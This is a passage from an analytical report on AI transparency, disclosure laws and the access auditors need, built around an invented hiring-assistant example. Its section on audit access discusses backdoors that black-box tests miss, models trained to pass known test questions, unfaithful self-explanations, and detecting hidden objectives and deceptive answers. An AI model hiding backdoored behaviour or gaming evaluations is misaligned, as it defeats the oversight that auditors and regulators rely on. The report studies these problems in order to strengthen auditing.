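The audit also found that the median benchmark was only 10.7% documented, equivalent to three of the scheme's 28 fields. This figure probably understates how much documentation exists, because much of the descriptive information comes from automatically generated benchmark records, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark without a record might still be described in a paper that the software hadn't connected to it.

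For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for. Even so, another tester might get a noticeably different score from the single published one an employer relies on.

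### What the fall in the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the size of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

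The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable, so the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues reworked 36, introduced 55 new ones, and made several of them stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point by describing its model's abilities in vague terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

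The group of companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies that the Index scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, only five or six points lower than the year before, so about two-thirds of the overall fall came from scoring different companies. Seven of the nine fell, but IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

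In 2024, every company in the Index submitted its own report, often with facts it had never published before. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had to compile reports for six companies from public documents, and these scored about half as high as the reports that companies prepared themselves. Part of that gap may arise because secretive companies are less likely to submit their own reports.

Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports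 that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Some companies clearly became less open, but we can't tell from the average by how much.

The 2025 scores are more useful for showing what companies withhold. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published risk tests when they released the model, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

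No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, published the closest thing to an update, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It followed 13 organisations' progress in documenting what happens after they release a model. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found that companies were sharing more information privately but making uneven progress in sharing it publicly.

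### Hazards, trade secrets and paperwork

Companies have some good reasons for holding information back. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that details of a test for dangerous biological knowledge might help someone cause harm, and that publicity about the test might give others the idea. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Disclosure poses a milder risk for the hiring assistant, where applicants who knew the exact ranking rules could write their CVs to exploit them.

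This is a strong argument for withholding dangerous test questions and unfixed weaknesses, but it can't justify most of the gaps described above. Publishing a margin of error, the number of days staff had to interpret a test, or the temperature setting for a mathematics benchmark would not help anyone build a weapon.

The trade secrets argument applies to more kinds of information. Anthropic told the Index that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, using the same sentence each time. Google was more specific, saying that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts about a model, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers. Yet IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power, energy use and costs. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. IBM's openness shows that a company can sell models to businesses without keeping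 all of this secret, though it doesn't prove that Google could safely do the same, because a company that spends far more on a leading model has more to lose.

Companies may also have less openly stated reasons for withholding information that customers need. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could expose its developer to more lawsuits.

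Another objection is that disclosure turns into paperwork. Reuel and colleagues say that new forms and checklists duplicate work, and that people have historically been slow to adopt them. A completed form also doesn't prove that the developer considered the issue. About 85% of the environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found in model cards seemed to come from automatic tools, though these tools may well have recorded useful facts.

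Worse, a company might publish impressive documents that have little to do with safety, which critics call *safetywashing*. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* recommends asking only for information that bears on safety outcomes. It also recommends that a model's card agree with its usage policy and licence, which would make selective disclosure harder to sustain. For example, if the hiring vendor's documentation said that a recruiter should review every rejection, but its contract let employers reject applicants automatically, anyone who compared the two would see the conflict.

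Automation could reduce the work of documentation, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. The easiest solution is probably for testing software to save the model version, prompts and settings whenever it runs a test. People could then spend their time on the questions that need judgement, such as why a threshold is reasonable.

### Tiered disclosure

Most of the remaining conflict is over information that would help a checker but be risky to publish. *Tiered disclosure* means giving different audiences different amounts of this information. Vishwarupe and colleagues attach three tiers to their claim inventory for research papers, and the Frontier Model Forum proposes three for tests of biological risk.

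| Tier | Vishwarupe and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, in enough detail to repeat the test | Research question, general method, models tested, an example question, main findings, limitations |
| Limited | Materials for a confidential panel or approved auditors; for the public, a summary, the reasons for redactions and the scope of the review | Detailed threats, methods and analysis for trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers |
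| Closed | A public explanation of why nobody outside can review the materials | Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets, for the developer and, where appropriate, certain others such as government agencies |

The two schemes have similar-looking tiers but different incentives. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat publication as the default, and a company that restricts its evidence has to make a weaker claim. Materials that only a confidential panel has reviewed can give a claim strong but qualified support. The Forum restricts circulation by default and widens it only when there is high confidence that this is safe. A developer faces no penalty under the Forum's scheme for keeping a test private. The scheme also treats commercial secrets and dangerous information alike in places, which could let a company present a business reason as a safety reason.

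Companies could also abuse the stricter scheme by classifying harmless material as dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers be able to challenge a company's choice of tier, and that the confidential panel check whether the material is sensitive.

The Forum's brief makes a useful exception for *absence claims*, which are claims that a model lacks some property, such as a dangerous ability. It reports that some experts want developers to be more open when they make these claims. If the model really lacks the ability, publishing the test should reveal little that would help an attacker. But the details could be hazardous if the testers missed an ability that the model has. Outside review is also one of the best ways to discover such a mistake, so a sensible compromise might be for independent experts to examine the materials before the developer publishes them.

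STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. Readers must then trust the third party, rather than the developer, about the omitted details.

Recent releases have moved partway towards this. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the public could read a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outside bodies. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently available. Even so, important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not repeat the safety tests.

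Redactions are easier to accept when an independent reader has seen the redacted material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* and did not need their approval to publish. Still, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that METR's report omits some context without marking each omission. The paper recommends that developers have only narrow rights to redact, and that evaluators keep control of the text and say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Developers may be less willing to volunteer on those terms, however.

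### A record for the hiring assistant

The vendor could use these ideas to document its claim that at most 2% of the assistant's answers about ranking are false. All the details in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When applicants ask in English how the employer ranks them, at most 2% of answers are false |
| System | Release 4.2 on a named version of the developer's model, with the system prompts and filters that applicants encounter |
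| Use | One employer, customer service jobs |
| Test | 1,000 real questions, one answer each; temperature 0.2; answers of up to 300 words |
| Example question | "Will a year away from work count against me?" |
| Judges | Two people from outside the vendor, who compared each answer with the ranking rules and disagreed about 14 |
| Result | 9 false answers, or 0.9%; 95% confidence interval 0.5% to 1.7% |
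| Comparison | The employer's recruiters gave false answers about 2% of the time |
| Known failures | 5 of the 9 false answers were about illness or career gaps, the subject of 100 of the questions |
| Withheld | The ranking rules and the full set of questions, which the employer's auditor has seen |
| Unknown to the vendor | What the developer trained the original model on; the developer holds this information |
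| Not covered | Other languages and jobs, and whether the ranking itself is fair |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the model, the assistant, the job criteria or the cut-off changes |
| Challenges | A named team, which replies within 30 days |

NTIA noticed that readers can't tell whether a company is hiding a detail or doesn't have it. The separate entries for withheld and unknown information address this problem. The Transparency Index now takes a similar approach, generally giving a company the point if the company says it lacks the information and names the organisation it depends on for it.

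The entry on known failures is the most important. Overall, the vendor meets its 2% limit, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. But for questions about illness or career gaps, 5 of 100 answers were false, and the whole confidence interval, from about 2.2% to 11.2%, is above the limit. An employer that saw only the overall result would have no reason to suspect that the assistant was misleading the applicants who most needed a correct answer.

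## Disclosure required by law and by voluntary codes

The hiring vendor wrote that record of its test voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some companies to disclose information of this kind, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. But most of these requirements apply to developers of very large models, and little of what they must disclose would help the employer or an applicant.

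### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act has rules for general-purpose models such as the one the hiring assistant is built on. Article 53 requires developers to give different information to the authorities, to companies that build on their models, and to the public. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to meet them for older models.

The authorities can ask for technical documentation that covers the model's design, its training data, the computing power and energy used to train it, and the developer's tests and their results. Companies that build on the model get less. The developer has to explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own legal duties, but the Act's minimum list of information for them doesn't include test results. The list covers matters such as permitted uses, size, licence, accepted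 inputs and types of training data, so the hiring vendor could receive everything on it without learning how often the model refuses harmful prompts.

The developer writes a public summary of its training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template has sections for public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and text from other models. Large developers have to name the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, measured by amount of content, but do not have to list individual pages or books.

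Developers of free, open-source models need to write only the public summary and a copyright policy, unless the model poses a *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form combines the information for the authorities and for downstream companies, and marks who is entitled to each item. A company that signs the Code's transparency chapter agrees to answer downstream companies' requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. A company that signs the safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk,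 agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing a voluntary code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". They carry no *presumption of conformity*, a rule under which authorities assume that a company following an approved standard is obeying the law. The European Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers may rely on a code that the Commission approves.

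Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information.

### The delay for hiring software

The AI Act generally treats software that filters or ranks job applications as *high-risk*. The vendor must compile technical documentation, register the software in a public EU database and give the employer instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the software is, what risks the vendor knows about and, where appropriate, how well the software works for particular groups of people.

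These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new date covers employment systems. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

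Many products will be exempt for longer, because a vendor that has sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its product early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

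The deferral doesn't apply to the transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The vendor must therefore already design the assistant so that applicants know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

From December 2027, the vendor and its developer must also have a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Under a separate rule, when a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use, and many providers seem likely to add that sentence to their terms.

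The amendment lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy records, and order the company to explain its system and give them access to it. These powers cover products whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and products that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The hiring vendor uses another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it instead. National bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the vendor's documentation through that authority and use it to check a fairness claim that the vendor never published.

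### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law does not cover the hiring vendor, even if it builds on a frontier model, because the vendor has not itself used that much computing power.

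A large developer has to publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it sets danger thresholds, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. Every frontier developer, large or small, has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer's report also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all the required information. A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from its internal use of the models, normally every three months.

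*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition would not cover a hiring assistant that rejected every applicant in California with a career gap.

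New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act closer to California's law. The changes also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

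The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds as SB 53 and almost the same lists of contents. But the framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail", and a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must identify the company's offices, main owners and contact people, but needn't mention safety. New York's financial regulator could require more by making further rules.

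Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as following the "same core regulatory template". The law adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Developers must publish their frameworks and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The maximum penalties match New York's, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor.

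*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, published by Public.Law, caps California's penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The EU's 3% maximum would be $300 million for the larger developer. A developer could commit several violations, but the state penalties are small compared with the revenue from a leading model. None of the three laws lets an employer or an applicant sue over a violation, and only the state attorney general can seek the penalties.

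California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies to much smaller companies. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that, since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use have had to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. These include the data's general sources, its approximate size and how it relates to the system's purpose. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the duty also covers data used for testing and fine-tuning. The hiring vendor would therefore probably have to mention its collection of old CVs, because applicants in California can ask the assistant questions. A general description might be enough, though, so readers may not learn which employers' past decisions the collection contains. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on the state's general consumer law.

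### Voluntary reports and technical standards

The closest thing to an international disclosure form is a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. The questionnaire covers how a company finds and manages risks, secures its systems and reports on them. The OECD published the first completed questionnaires in April 2025, but it doesn't check that the answers are true. Companies all answer the same questions, but mostly in their own words and about procedures. A reader can compare how two companies say they organise red-teaming, but usually not what the red teams found.

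The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets them. A certificate would show that the hiring vendor has procedures for testing its assistant, but not that at most 2% of the assistant's answers are false. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, is closer to a disclosure standard, since it gives companies a common vocabulary for describing an AI system to different audiences.

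US lawmakers tend to start from a 2023 framework for managing AI risk by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, correctly describes the framework as entirely voluntary. It also calls it the only generally recognised framework of its kind, which overlooks ISO/IEC 42001.

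European standards will have more legal force than the Code of Practice. Once the EU lists a *harmonised standard* in its official journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide. Europe's standards bodies have been writing a set of these standards for high-risk AI systems. A draft on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025, but the set was late, which was one of the reasons the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

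### What each recipient gets

The table leaves out incident reports and the Illinois audit.

| Rule | Public | Regulator | Downstream company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request; reports on systemic risk from companies that sign the Code's safety chapter | Abilities, limits, technical requirements, types of training data |
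| EU, high-risk systems such as hiring software, from December 2027 | Entry in the EU database | Technical documentation on request | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks |
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing beyond the public documents |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing separate | Nothing beyond the public summary |
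| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework; transparency report | Summaries of risks from internal use; statement of ownership and contacts | Nothing beyond the public documents |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Framework; transparency report | Summaries of risks from internal use; disclosure statement | Nothing beyond the public documents |
| OECD questionnaire, voluntary | Answers about procedures | Nothing separate | Nothing beyond the public answers |

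If an employer in Dublin buys the hiring assistant in December 2026, the AI Act won't yet entitle it to any test results from the vendor. The employer can read the developer's public summary of training content, but the developer gives the more useful documents about the model to the vendor. An applicant will be told that she is talking to a machine.

If the same employer buys a new product after 2 December 2027, it will get instructions that include accuracy figures. The instructions must also cover known circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk, so the vendor should probably mention that its false answers were concentrated among questions about illness and career gaps. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the vendor to state the number of questions, the number of false answers or a confidence interval. The employer will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system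 to help make decisions about them. Applicants who are seriously affected by a decision will also be able to ask the employer to explain what part the system played.

An employer in Sacramento would find the developer's framework and transparency report online, along with training data summaries from the developer and probably the vendor. It could learn how the developer tests for help with biological weapons, but not how the assistant treats an applicant's year of illness. The applicant could read the same pages, but the state frontier laws were not meant to help her. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) points out that SB 315 differs from the usual AI bills about bias or consumer disclosures. Anti-discrimination law still applies, but it doesn't give her a test report before she complains.

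### Published, truthful or tested

Several of these duties only require developers to publish information. A developer complies with AB 2013 by posting a summary that covers the twelve topics, and nobody has to compare the summary with the data. The basic part of SB 53's transparency report is similar.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act go further on catastrophic risk by prohibiting frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about that risk or how they manage it. The ban does not apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly relied on a weak but reasonable test would therefore not break the law if its claim turned out to be wrong. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalties in both laws for breaking it apply only to large ones.

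Neither law prescribes a specific safety test. A large developer has to follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. Developers used to publish these frameworks at their own discretion, so making them legally binding is a real advance, but the developer still decides what to promise. For instance, it has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how much they took part in assessing each model, but it could truthfully report that they took no part. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" compared with an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

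The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. From December 2027, vendors of high-risk products will also have to test them before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and examine their data for bias. This is close to the checkable claim that a careful employer would want, but a hiring vendor will assess its own compliance. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a pre-sale assessment by an outside body. The authorities can inspect a vendor's documents and fine it for giving them incorrect information, though they may not look until someone complains.

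In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguish between meeting a legal requirement, which a developer can often do with its own documents, and making a claim that outsiders can verify. They rated seven laws and codes by comparing how much access to a model each one's evidence requires with how much independent testers routinely get. They gave SB 53 the worst rating. They thought that verifying its claims about catastrophic abilities would require examining the model's internal workings, which outside testers seldom get to do. For the EU's rules on systemic risk, they thought better access arrangements could close the gap.

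These ratings involve much judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu overstate their case when they write that SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's civil penalties, since SB 53 does have small ones. Their argument applies mainly to claims that a model lacks some hidden property. They accept that ordinary tests of a system's outputs are often good enough for claims about demographic bias. If they are right, the state frontier laws leave out the claims for which lawmakers could most easily demand good evidence.

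### Whether the law should prescribe one format

California's and New York's legislatures both found that developers' voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient", and both called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information. But neither law contains a standard form. Each lists topics and lets developers choose their tests, their measures and how much detail to include in a summary, so two developers could comply fully and still publish reports that can't be compared.

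Comparable reports might help honest sellers. Tomei and colleagues give a formula for what a risky purchase is worth to a cautious buyer:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, which measures the buyer's uncertainty, and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose an employer expects the hiring assistant to save it €100,000, with a standard deviation of €60,000, and λ is 1. The assistant is then worth €40,000 to the employer. If comparable test reports halved the uncertainty, the value would rise to €70,000, and a vendor with good results could charge more.

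The same formula suggests why the market may not produce such reports by itself. E(X) is the employer's own return, so it excludes the losses of an applicant whom the assistant wrongly rejects, unless she sues or bad publicity costs the employer money. A buyer may therefore ask for evidence that the product saves time but never ask whether it is fair.

The main argument against a compulsory format is that the science isn't ready. Tests change quickly, and a form that fixed today's benchmarks would soon collect useless numbers. Seth and Sankarapu describe a worse possibility, in which a law accepts an easy test as evidence, later laws tend to copy it, and developers have less reason to work on a harder one. They give this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but don't claim to have proved the mechanism. Making legal duties depend on standards that don't exist yet can also delay the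 duties, as happened in the EU. On the other hand, Hochul complained that New York's first bill was too vague, and companies can waste money guessing what a vague duty requires.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a state can make companies disclose, because forcing a company to publish information regulates its speech, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI's appeal was still pending in July. The law's supporters include the Knight Institute, a free-speech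 organisation, which argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing, which suggests that companies can comply without revealing anything vital, at least at the level of detail they chose.

These objections are much stronger against a law that prescribes the test than against one that prescribes what companies must report about it. A company can state which version of a model it tested, how many questions it used, who judged the answers, what threshold it set beforehand and how uncertain the result is, even while the science of testing is immature. These details would stay useful when the benchmarks changed. They are also facts, and a state can probably compel a company to publish facts more easily than its opinion of a risk. A sensible law could require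 these details now and leave the choice of test open until standards improve.

The American frontier laws exempt small firms from most duties, and SB 53's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A firm's size is a reasonable guide to catastrophic risk for now, though according to the same findings smaller developers may pose such risks in future. Size is a poor guide to the risk of unfair hiring, because a vendor with 20 employees could rank a million applicants.

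The EU's amendment reduces the paperwork instead. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to submit technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to design, but their products must meet the same requirements. This seems the better approach, because filling in the form takes much less time than the testing. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a basic model card took about 40 minutes to write. If each of the vendor's two judges spent one minute on each of the 1,000 answers about ranking, they would need more than 33 hours between them. Exempting the vendor from the test would save more time, but it would leave the employer with nothing to check.

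## Getting the access that a check requires

Even if the vendor's test record is detailed, the employer has to take the results on trust unless someone else can repeat the test. Repeating it depends on what the vendor and the developer let outsiders see and do.

### Levels of access

*Public documents* are the easiest evidence to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Documents can reveal omissions and contradictions, but not whether the published figures are true or whether the company withheld a bad result.

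*Black-box access* means being able to send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. With it, one false answer to an applicant is enough to show that a failure exists, and testers can measure how often a given set of questions produces failures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. But black-box tests can't prove that a failure never happens, and they seldom show why a failure occurred.

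An evaluator who can use only the public product may conclude that the model lacks an ability when a filter has simply blocked its answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes fuller kinds of black-box access, in which the developer switches off the filters or supplies a version of the model without refusal training.

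*Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. Suppose the assistant has a 3% chance of answering "no" when an applicant asks whether career gaps count. A black-box tester would have to repeat the question about 1,100 times to estimate that figure to within one percentage point. Someone who can see the probabilities can read it off. Charnock and colleagues also put *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data, at this level. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show, so it gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

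*White-box access* lets an auditor examine the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the calculations it performs on each input. The auditor can search for failures more efficiently and look for signs that the model uses information it shouldn't. White-box access gives the most direct evidence about hidden aims, but it can't show how an employer's recruiters use the model's rankings.

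Access to *records and staff* covers training data, source code, internal test results and interviews with employees. An auditor needs it to check claims about conduct, such as that the vendor chose its 2% limit before running the test. It also helps to trace a fault to its cause. Testing is still necessary, because a company may keep excellent records of a system that works badly. White-box access can't replace access to records and staff, because a model's weights don't show who made a decision or why.

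### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need white-box access and records for a high level of scrutiny. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail.

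Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Black-box testers can only collect conversations in which it doesn't seem to. If an auditor examined the model's internal calculations and found no trace of the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

This argument is strongest for absence claims. A claim that at most 2% of answers are false is about outputs, so a black-box test can check it directly.

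Later research found that white-box audits can also reveal bias that black-box tests miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) identified a pattern in each model's internal calculations that corresponded to gender or race. They strengthened or weakened the pattern and measured how the model's decisions changed. For comparison, they ran black-box tests that changed only the wording of the input. When the legal model Saul-7B judged invented court cases, the black-box test found a gap of less than three percentage points between its conviction rates for Black and white defendants, but the white-box test gave a sensitivity score of about 20%. On university admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so the white-box method doesn't find bias everywhere.

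The black-box result also depended heavily on how the prompt indicated race. When Cyberey and colleagues stated the defendant's race instead of implying it through dialect, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones. When they repeated the white-box test with a pattern drawn from different data, the score kept its direction but fell from about 20% to 5%, so its direction seems more trustworthy than its size. They tested only fairly small models with downloadable weights, and the score measures how decisions respond to an artificial change inside the model. A high score would be a good reason to investigate the hiring vendor's ranking, but it wouldn't refute a claim about how many women reached a recruiter.

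White-box access also improves the chances of finding a hidden aim, but it can't yet certify that a model has none. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with tools for interpreting the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. In another experiment, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. But some other interpretability tools have done no better than random baselines.

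### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the *audit gap* as the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence requires and the access that independent checkers have. Their ratings of seven laws and codes come from a list of 21, published in May 2026. A green rating means that checkers routinely have enough access, amber means that better arrangements could close the gap, and red means that checkers don't yet have the necessary access on any scale.

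In their table, three of the 21 are red: California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Sixteen are amber. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

Seth and Sankarapu, who both work for the AI company Lexsi Labs, based these ratings on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also don't apply their rule consistently. Eight of the amber entries require only black-box access, which independent testers routinely have, so they should be green under the rule. SB 53 is red and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk are amber, although the table lists the same kinds of access for both. The idea of an audit gap is useful, but the number of entries in each colour means little.

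Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice says that outside evaluators of these models should get "appropriate" access, which it treats as at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 came out before the Code, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after it. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

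Part of the gap in this case was a lack of time, which Seth and Sankarapu's ratings don't measure. A developer could close that part by giving evaluators the model earlier or releasing it later. The size of the remaining gap, in depth of access, depends on what "appropriate" means. In their own reading of the Code, Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest advances or when the release decision depends on the result.

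### Obstacles for uninvited testers

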